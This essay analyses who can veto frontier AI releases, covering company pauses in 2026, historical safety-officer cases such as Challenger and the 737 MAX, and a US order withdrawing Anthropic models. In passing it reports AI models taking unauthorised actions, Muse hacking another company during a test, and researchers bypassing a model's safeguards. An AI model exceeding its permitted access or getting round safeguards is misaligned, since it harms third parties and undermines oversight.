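The public evidence on Meta's delay of Muse is mainly Zuckerberg's own statement. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. That gave him a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves. The month before, Muse had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration. It is unclear whether this caused the delay. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so nobody inside the company could have forced him to wait for long.

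### Anthropic's pauses

In its first pause of 2026, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the engineers could not return to their old roles until their teams met certain security criteria.

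Those criteria may have given someone a real sign-off right, depending on who judged whether the engineers had met them. An independent security team could have kept the engineers off new products for as long as it saw problems. If product managers made the judgment, the criteria were little more than a work plan.

In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said holding models back had led to "costly delays". Tech Trenches describes the pause more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until the company improves its classifiers, programs that detect misuse. Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

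Anthropic separately delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided to require better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said he might extend the delay if "we are not satisfied" with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He did not mention any safety officer refusing to approve the training run.

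A delay in training may also do less for safety than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on making later models more capable. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI took over more of the research. These figures are very uncertain because they come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed, but they suggest that the number of weeks a company announces is a poor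 measure of how much it has slowed down.

### Stronger review or convenient delay

One reading of the events of 2026 is that internal review has started to work. OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product because of specific test results, and Anthropic gave up part of its lead over its rivals. Two years earlier, OpenAI's staff complained that they had only a week to test GPT-4o. The incidents of July 2026 probably gave safety staff more influence, since they could now point to real attacks when arguing for caution.

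Critics think companies delay when it suits them. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed the training delay as a business risk in its October prospectus, then presented it in November as an example of responsible leadership. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing the products that brought in revenue.

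Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved the training date, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. It is less convincing when it links the timing of the company's warnings to product launches and fundraising, because Anthropic does both so often that almost any warning would fall close to one. Tech Trenches also admits that it cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

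Readers of StanislavKrym's post had the same disagreement. Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as routine. A third reader thought that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible only if the employee could tell it from a real one.

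The two readings are partly compatible. After July 2026, a company that released a badly behaved model could expect lawsuits and angry customers, so even a chief executive who cared only about profit had more reason to listen to the company's safety staff. Their advice would then change more releases even though they had no more power. The improvement might not last, because the company could go back to overruling them if a rival pulled ahead and caution was no longer good for business.

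A veto would be better proven if a safety body stopped a release that the chief executive wanted and the company badly needed. None of the cases from 2026 clearly fits. GPT-6.1 Astra had specific faults, but OpenAI had other new models to offer. Holding back Mythos was a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic, but Amodei says the company made that choice itself. The 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest case where a company had both a commercial reason to launch and a warning from its own testers, and OpenAI launched it. OpenAI has since changed its rules, so it might decide differently now.

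Safety tests and the people who run them probably changed some releases in 2026, most clearly the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they seem to have done so by persuading company leaders. Thezvi observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover this, or why he would then stop.

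## When do safety officers inside an organisation block, and when do they give way?

A safety officer whose approval is needed for a launch can err by approving something that does harm or by blocking something harmless. Either mistake hurts her, for example by damaging her reputation or losing her a promotion or her job. *B* is how much a harmful approval hurts her, and *C* is how much a needless block does.

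If the chance of harm is *p*, approving costs her *pB* on average, and blocking costs her (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper for her when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is her *blocking threshold*, which here is the probability of harm above which she blocks. If *B* is 90 and *C* is 10, the threshold is 10%. If *B* is 20 and *C* is 80, it is 80%.

Both costs are her own, and they can be very different from the costs to society. In the earlier example, where a release might do $5 billion of harm and refusing it costs $300 million, the public would want her to block at any risk above 6%. If her personal threshold is 80%, she would approve many releases the public would want stopped.

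The formula also assumes, optimistically, that a refusal does her no harm if she was right. When she blocks a launch, often nobody finds out whether it would have gone wrong, and her colleagues may resent the delay either way. If she incurs *C* for every refusal, she should block only when *p* is above *C*/*B*. With a *B* of 90 and a *C* of 10, the threshold is about 11%, so this makes little difference. With a *B* of 20 and a *C* of 80, she should never block.

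Few people make such a calculation, and the officer may not know *p* even roughly. The rule still helps us work out why real holders of these rights blocked or gave way.

### Challenger, 1986

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets and had to certify in writing that they were ready to fly. On 27 January 1986 its engineers learned that the launch site might be at about 26°F (−3°C) when the shuttle launched the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints slower to seal. That evening, in a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

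This advice was close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour, after which the company recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart the next day, and its seven crew members died.

The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident includes testimony on how the burden of proof shifted during the call. Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, argued that NASA had flown 24 times without a minimum temperature for the joints. In his view, Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch and had to justify it.

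Someone on the call asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern. He had no data to do so, although he and a colleague had been trying to get some since October. He could only say that the cold was "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that hot gas had leaked past a seal even on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but two flights were little evidence.

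Lund testified that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. He noticed only days later that this reversed their usual position. A holder who needs such proof before refusing has a threshold near 100%, whatever *B* and *C* are.

During the private discussion, Thiokol's senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. This probably raised *C*, because a manager who wrongly delays a launch has annoyed the customer, while an engineer has just been too careful. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and the commission concluded that they had reversed the advice "to accommodate a major customer".

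The managers remembered it differently. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and he and Lund described a calm discussion of the facts. Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider. He accepted that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch, a question that has become the most famous sign of pressure that night. But he thought only people in the room with him in Florida had heard it, so the people who gave way may never have heard it.

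The engineers had more potential allies than they knew. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had heard about the 53°F limit. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, knew that Thiokol had raised a concern, but said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all its engineers opposed the flight. Such claims are easy to make after a disaster, but the managers at Marshall had kept the dispute at their own level, so nobody above them had to rule on it. Mulloy had also waived a formal launch constraint on the joints for six flights in a row, and the senior officials in charge of the launch did not know the constraint existed.

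At the end of the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new advice, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still thought the launch was wrong, but he believed that managers had the right to decide after hearing the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers there. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the flight. He was thinking about *B*, but he had no authority to withhold his company's signature.

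### The shuttle flight of July 2006

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia was destroyed on re-entry, with its crew, after foam from its fuel tank broke a hole in its wing. Three years later NASA was preparing Discovery for flight STS-121 with a tank that could still shed foam from the "ice-frost ramps" covering its external metal fittings. NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both marked the flight certificate "no-go". *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that they also wrote on it by hand that they did not object to the flight going ahead. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the flight.

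NASA had formally classed the risk as unacceptable, for the first time in the shuttle's history. The classification meant that foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. If "probably" means at least an even chance, the risk was at least about 0.7% per flight and 11% over the roughly 17 flights NASA still planned. Griffin disagreed with the classification, and O'Connor himself thought the risk was only slightly above the threshold for it.

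O'Connor and Scolese treated losing the shuttle and losing the crew as separate risks. If foam damaged Discovery badly, the astronauts could stay on the International Space Station until a rescue flight arrived. Their joint statement (NASA, 2006) called for a redesign of the ramps before the flight but accepted that the crew could return safely. The station made the worst outcome much less bad, which lowered *B*.

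This argument had a weak point, because the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor admitted approving the rescue flight would be a difficult decision. But waiting might not have solved the problem quickly. Spaceflight Now reports that a large chunk of a redesigned ramp had blown off in a wind tunnel, while the old design had lost only a little foam.

The two men also risked much less by refusing than Thiokol would have. Under NASA's rules, a refusal sent the decision to the administrator and did not in itself stop the flight. O'Connor said he had voted no partly to make sure the decision was made at the highest level. According to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006), a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable.

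They could have appealed, but only to Griffin, who had already accepted the risk at the review. He wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. O'Connor said he was not going to "throw my badge down" over a risk that the right person had knowingly accepted.

Discovery flew in July and returned safely. It probably would have even if the safety chief's estimate of the risk was correct, so the flight does not show who was right. The process was clearly better than in 1986, because the man who overrode the objections had heard them in full.

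### Boeing's representatives and the 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Boeing's own employees had been responsible for part of the checking of the plane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some of them act as its "authorized representatives" and confirm that a design meets its rules. They hold a delegated sign-off right, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

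The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, the problems that later caused the crashes. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not take them to the FAA. In 2013 a representative had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training.

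In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the unit that did this work, and more than 520 people took part. Among the representatives who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA. The survey does not show how many of them approved something they would otherwise have refused. Even so, if two in five representatives feel undue pressure, *C* is high for many of them.

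Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of the employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. But that knowledge is of little use to employees who expect to suffer for reporting it.

A representative who did go to the FAA could not be sure of its support. The House committee describes several cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In an internal survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns. Boeing was also in a hurry, because Airbus was selling a competing plane, the A320neo.

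The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the plane's certification followed the rules. However, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General separately found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the representatives enough independence. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that limits in the FAA's guidance and procedures led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's problem was therefore partly one of information.

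The penalties for pressuring representatives were small. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure, according to Claims Journal (2020). Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations, HSToday reports. Lion Air, whose plane was the first to crash, had ordered 230 planes from Boeing for $22 billion in 2011, so the settlement was about 1% of the average price of a plane in that order. In a report on Boeing's factories, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) said the FAA was still struggling to address allegations of undue pressure.

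### Risk officers at banks

Case studies of disasters leave out the veto holders who refused and were right, because no disaster followed. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by the finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, avoids this problem by covering more than 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States from 1995 to 2010.

Each bank's score for the strength of its risk management depended on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and one of the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

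Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. Their shares also fell less on their worst days. Over the whole period, banks with a high score in one year tended to have lower risk in the next.

It is harder to show that the risk officers caused this. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the bank would have done well without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in caution between banks. But a new chief executive might make a bank more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year, and the comparison would then overstate the officer's effect.

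The study also measured rank and pay but did not count refusals. A well-paid officer may find it easier to stand up to traders, or may just be heard earlier. High pay can also discourage refusals if much of it depends on the bank's profits, because then a refusal costs the officer money. The results are consistent with status lowering *C*, but they do not prove it.

### The Qualified Person in medicine

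The EU's 2001 medicines directive requires every drug manufacturer to have at least one *Qualified Person*, an employee with an unusually strong right to block sales. No batch of a medicine may go on sale until she has certified in a register that the manufacturer made and tested it as the law and the product's licence require. She needs a relevant degree and practical experience, so a company can't appoint a manager just because he is compliant.

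She is personally accountable for this, which raises *B*. If she neglects her duties, the national authority can take disciplinary or administrative action against her and suspend her in the meantime, and in some countries she may be prosecuted. Her name is in the register, so it is clear who approved a bad batch.

The Qualified Person's *C* is lower than an ordinary employee's, although she usually works for the manufacturer or under contract to it. The manufacturer can dismiss her, but it must tell the authority at once if it replaces her unexpectedly, and it may have to explain the dismissal to the people who inspect its factory. It also can't sell the batch until it finds another Qualified Person willing to sign and take on the same liability.

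Her task is easier than that of Thiokol's engineers in one important way. The product's licence sets limits for each test, such as how much of an impurity a tablet may contain. A batch that fails cannot be released, and she does not have to prove that it would hurt anyone. A regulator has already decided that the medicine itself is safe enough to sell. Her right is therefore a better model for checking that a product matches an agreed standard than for deciding what the standard should be.

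Nobody appears to publish regular counts of how often Qualified Persons refuse a batch or sign one under pressure. The law gives them good reasons to refuse, but that is weaker evidence than a record of their decisions.

### How AI safety staff compare

The table compares the holders' circumstances with those of safety staff at AI companies.

| Condition | Thiokol, 1986 | NASA officials, 2006 | Boeing's representatives | Qualified Person | AI safety staff |
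|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On those who wanted to stop | On those who wanted to fly, until Griffin accepted the risk | On Boeing, at least formally | On the manufacturer | Often unclear |
| Deadline | The next morning | Shuttle's retirement in 2010 | Competition with Airbus | Delivery dates | Launch dates and rivals |
| Career security | Dependent on a major customer | No known threat | Boeing managed their careers | Regulator learns of a sudden replacement | Weak, except for founders |
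| Information | Worrying but incomplete | Extensive | Known inside Boeing, but not all passed on | Test results for each batch | Extensive, but tests can miss dangers |
| Allies | Not told in time | Other engineers | Unreliable support from the FAA | The regulator | Some colleagues and directors |
| Personal liability | Not a clear factor | Their names on the certificate | Apparently little | Yes | No special liability |
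| Could the harm be reversed? | No | Crew could perhaps be rescued | No | Partly, by recall | Access can end, but damage remains |

AI safety staff are most like Thiokol's engineers when they have a worry they can't measure, as the testers of the 2025 update to GPT-4o did. OpenAI later promised that such concerns could block a launch, which should shift some of the burden of proof back to those who want to release. But testers still have to speak up a few days before a launch and persuade a manager, who must decide how much weight to give a concern without measurements.

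Safety frameworks could settle the burden of proof in advance, as a medicine's licence does, by specifying exactly which results a model must achieve. Some thresholds come close to this, but many promises are too vague. A precise limit is also harder to set for an AI model than for an impurity in a tablet, because nobody has a full list of the ways a model could do harm.

Career security is a larger gap. An AI company that dismisses its head of safety usually does not have to explain the dismissal to a regulator. Many employees also own shares in the company, so a refusal that hurts the business costs them money. But a good AI researcher can probably find another job more easily than a Thiokol engineer could in 1986. A co-founder such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan is even more secure, but he may have much more money at stake.

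Refusing is also safer with allies, as OpenAI's directors learned when most of the staff sided with Sam Altman in November 2023. AI safety staff have fewer outside allies than a Qualified Person does. Evaluators can support them with a report but cannot protect their jobs. STS-121 suggests that it helps if objections can go straight to the organisation's leaders. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are supposed to meet the safety teams regularly, so a worried employee there has a better chance of reaching a director than Boisjoly had of reaching the launch director.

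AI safety staff have little to fear from a wrong approval. If criminals attack a hospital with a model released a year earlier, many people will have worked on its safeguards, and it will be hard to blame whoever signed. Personal liability like the Qualified Person's would raise *B*, but the liability would have to be severe. With *B* at 20 and *C* at 80, lowering the threshold from 80% to 20% would mean either raising *B* to 320 or cutting *C* to 5. It may therefore be more practical to make staff less timid by protecting those who refuse than by threatening those who approve.

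Heavy liability could also make the holder too strict. The public tends to blame drug regulators more for a harmful medicine than for a late one. An AI officer who risked prosecution might likewise refuse to release any model she did not fully understand, which could mean every frontier model.

It is reasonable to accept more risk when a mistake can be reversed. A staged release or a recall can give an AI company that chance, but like the space station in 2006, these fallbacks help only if they would work. OpenAI took about two months to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic in 2026, so before approving a release because it can be withdrawn, a safety officer should ask how long the company would take to notice a problem.

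## What did the US government gain by blocking Claude Fable 5 and limiting GPT-5.6?

Government officials can block a release more easily than a company's own safety staff can, because the company cannot fire the officials. In June 2026, US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another to a short list of customers. No statute gave them the power to approve AI releases. They gained a new safeguard and somewhat more access to Anthropic's work, but the larger gain was probably that AI companies now knew the government would act.

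### The voluntary review

All the leading American developers already let the government test their models before release, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

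On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to add a more formal review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It has three main parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified test of its hacking abilities.
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
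3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Trump rejected a draft in May that asked for 90 days of access, and an early version would have made the review mandatory. In the final text, nothing in the section on the review authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That limit applies only to that section, though, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still act against a model if it found a suitable law.

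The agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so the review did not yet exist when Anthropic launched its new models a week later.

### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then reported a way around some of those safeguards, though Anthropic said the workaround gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models.

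Amazon raised its concerns with Anthropic first. It then took them to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about the Mythos models because large banks planned to use them, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. At 1 pm on Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models, citing a national-security threat that they did not explain. They gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the Axios account that Demir (2026) relays in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*. A formal letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm.

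Reuters saw the letter, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic would now need a licence to export the models or to let any foreign national use them, even inside the United States. If it disobeyed, it would face "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

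Lutnick's order formally barred only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order therefore worked as a recall. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment as well as the release.

Talks took place almost daily. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

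### Had the government already approved the launch?

People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch a few days before the release (article carried by the Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*). Sources told Reuters and Axios much the same. The Information reported only that officials had raised no objections when Anthropic announced its plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

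Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a different account, which an unnamed official gave to Axios. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The administration also claimed that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning.

These accounts could all be true. The testers may have been satisfied with Fable 5 while more senior officials were not, or the senior officials may have become worried only after Amazon came to them. The official may also have been talking about requests made after the launch. Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, which makes sense only after the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the daily meetings began after the government contacted the company on 12 June, which also fits a request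 made after the launch.

More outlets reported the approval than the request to wait, but the sources for the approval were mostly close to Anthropic and may have been the same few people. Because the tests were voluntary, nobody at CAISI was legally responsible for approving a release, so a friendly reply to Anthropic's plans might have counted as "approval". Nothing the testers told Anthropic bound Lutnick, who runs the department they work for.

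### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters also saw, listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its commitments combined existing work with new proposals. The table compares those commitments with what the company had done before.

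| Subject | Before 12 June | After 30 June | Likely gain for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Voluntary tests for nearly two years, including tests of Fable 5 | Wider early access to important models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | More thorough tests |
| Safeguards | Filters that already blocked many harmless requests | A new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases | A fix, perhaps sooner than otherwise |
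| Information | Published reports on misuse | Prompt notice of serious problems, and reports before publication | Earlier warning |
| Research | Joint work on testing | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power | More resources, but no public figure |
| Industry standards | Support for common rules | Work on a shared voluntary standard | Small |
| Customers for Mythos 5 | Anthropic planned the rollout with officials | Anthropic coordinates with officials before it adds more partners | More say over foreign partners |
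| Power to intervene | Untested | Lutnick may reimpose the controls | A believable threat |

The new safeguard counts as a gain only if Anthropic would not have added it anyway. Anthropic had already doubled its safeguards staff before the launch and promised to fix serious weaknesses as people found them, so it would probably have fixed this one too. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks. Anthropic had one in less than three weeks, and may well have hurried because of the order. But customers notice that the new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

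Most of the other commitments extend things Anthropic already did. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concludes that the company effectively restored the situation from before the order, apart from its promise to work more closely with the White House. That seems roughly right about the written terms. Anthropic had been negotiating over the June executive order for weeks, so if CAISI's testers had wanted earlier access or more help from its engineers, they could probably have got much of it by asking.

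None of the known terms requires Anthropic to check its users' nationality, which is odd because foreign access was the legal ground for the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted at the time that nobody had explained how the company had addressed this concern. Perhaps Lutnick thought the new filter made Fable 5 safe enough for foreigners to use. Or perhaps the government's real worry was the safeguards, and it used export control law because that was quickest.

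The government gained more say over Mythos 5, at least for a while. American officials had worried that one of its users, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China. On 26 June, Lutnick decided which organisations got the model back, and he could change the list at any time. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic was still consulting the government about foreign partners.

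The government also gained time. An official told Axios that Fable 5 should stay offline, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government's own systems were better protected. It was offline for 18 days. However, the order also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from security teams that were using it to find flaws before attackers did. Similar models from OpenAI stayed available. It is hard to tell whether American systems were any safer at the end of June than they would have been without the order.

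The remaining possible gain is the right to reimpose the controls. Lutnick can do so if Anthropic breaks its promises or if circumstances change, and the second condition is vague enough to cover almost anything. He gained no new legal power, because whatever power the 2018 act gives him existed before June. But until then no developer knew whether he would use it, and Anthropic now has to consider before each launch whether he might object.

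### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case followed within two weeks and involved no formal order. On 24 June, Sam Altman told employees that the government had asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder summarises. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI then shared its plans for a limited launch with senior officials, but Lutnick still phoned Altman to warn him not to go ahead until more agencies agreed.

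OpenAI began the limited launch on 26 June. *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, published by The Stack, cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. The Next Web (2026) described the launch as the first time an American company had released a frontier model with a government-managed list of users.

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the government's role differently. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Altman had told employees that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". He complained on X that he did not like the government "picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. His complaint would make little sense if officials were only receiving a list. They seem to have had a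 right to sign off on each early customer, although that right depended entirely on OpenAI's cooperation.

The general release came in July. The government therefore gained a delay of a few weeks, some influence over who used the model first, and more time to examine it. OpenAI said it was planning a phased release partly because it was uncertain about the model's abilities, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. In OpenAI's own tests, the model's hacking skills fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold.

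OpenAI said it disliked the arrangement and did not want it to become permanent, but agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. An invented example shows why agreeing made sense after the Fable order. Suppose agreeing delays general sales by three weeks, while refusing might lead to an order that delays them by eight. OpenAI should then agree if it thinks the chance of an order is above three in eight. Before 12 June, no company had seen such an order, and OpenAI might have put the chance much lower.

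Blocking Fable 5 may therefore have helped the government gain OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later. It is impossible to say how much the block mattered, because OpenAI was also helping officials design the new review and might have wanted their goodwill anyway.

### Why the companies complied

Export-control law was an odd legal basis for the order. Experts told Reuters that developers do not normally export AI models, because customers use them remotely, and that export-control rules do not cover remote access. If the experts are right, Anthropic might have defeated the order in court.

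But Anthropic would have had to wait for the court. Even if it had been certain to win after three months, settling got Fable 5 back more than ten weeks earlier, in exchange for promises that mostly required little of it. A judge might have suspended the order sooner, but judges are often reluctant to do so when the government cites national security. Anthropic could not safely keep the models running in the meantime, because its managers might have faced criminal charges if it was wrong about the law.

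If a month's delay costs Anthropic about $450 million, as in the earlier rough guess, the 18-day wait cost it about $270 million. Some customers had also built Fable 5 into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised these companies to find every tool that used the model, including automated ones, and to prepare for controls on other frontier models. A developer is a less attractive supplier if customers can lose access to its products in an afternoon, even after access is restored.

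Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility from the administration could have disrupted the sale. The Pentagon had named the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. A second lawsuit might have made the first harder to settle.

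The government had reasons to settle too. Officials and executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models during the dispute. Allies complained that Washington could cut off their access, and some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch". No developer knows how to make a model that nobody can trick, so if Lutnick had insisted on one, he would have had to keep Fable 5 offline indefinitely and explain why rival models could stay online.

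His position was therefore strong for a few weeks and would probably have weakened after that. The settlement fits this fairly well. Anthropic fixed the reported problem and promised to cooperate, but did not accept a general requirement to get permission for future releases.

### Defenders and critics

Officials defended the order as a national-security measure unrelated to the earlier disputes. One told the Financial Times that fixing the reported weakness could end the standoff, and the government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic fixed it. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If he was even partly right, it made sense to act first and discuss the evidence later. Tests before a release also cannot find every problem, so a government needs some way to respond to what people discover afterwards.

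Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, told Axios that the referee has to be separate from the players. He thinks even a government with limited technical skill should have authority over companies that profit from the releases.

Some of the critics want governments to have this kind of power. Anthropic had called for it two days before publishing *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said the process was neither transparent nor based on technical facts. Anthropic had received only spoken evidence before it had to comply. It argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

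Transformer also supports government oversight of dangerous models, but called this the worst version of a licensing regime because officials had acted after the release, without published thresholds or a formal test, under a law meant for something else. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought export controls were especially unsuitable because they cut off allied governments just when they needed the models for defence.

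Some evidence also suggests hostility towards Anthropic. The government did not order OpenAI to withdraw models that reportedly had comparable abilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted that each day proved his department had been right to throw Anthropic out. Ten days before the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the new review could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

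But Hegseth did not issue the order, and the evidence against a grudge is at least as strong as the evidence for one. The complaint came from Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. Mediafax's *Anthropic dezactivează cele mai noi modele de IA* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's relations with parts of the government had been improving. OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, also faced restrictions within two weeks. And an administration that wanted to ruin Anthropic would probably not have settled for a filter and some promises after 18 days.

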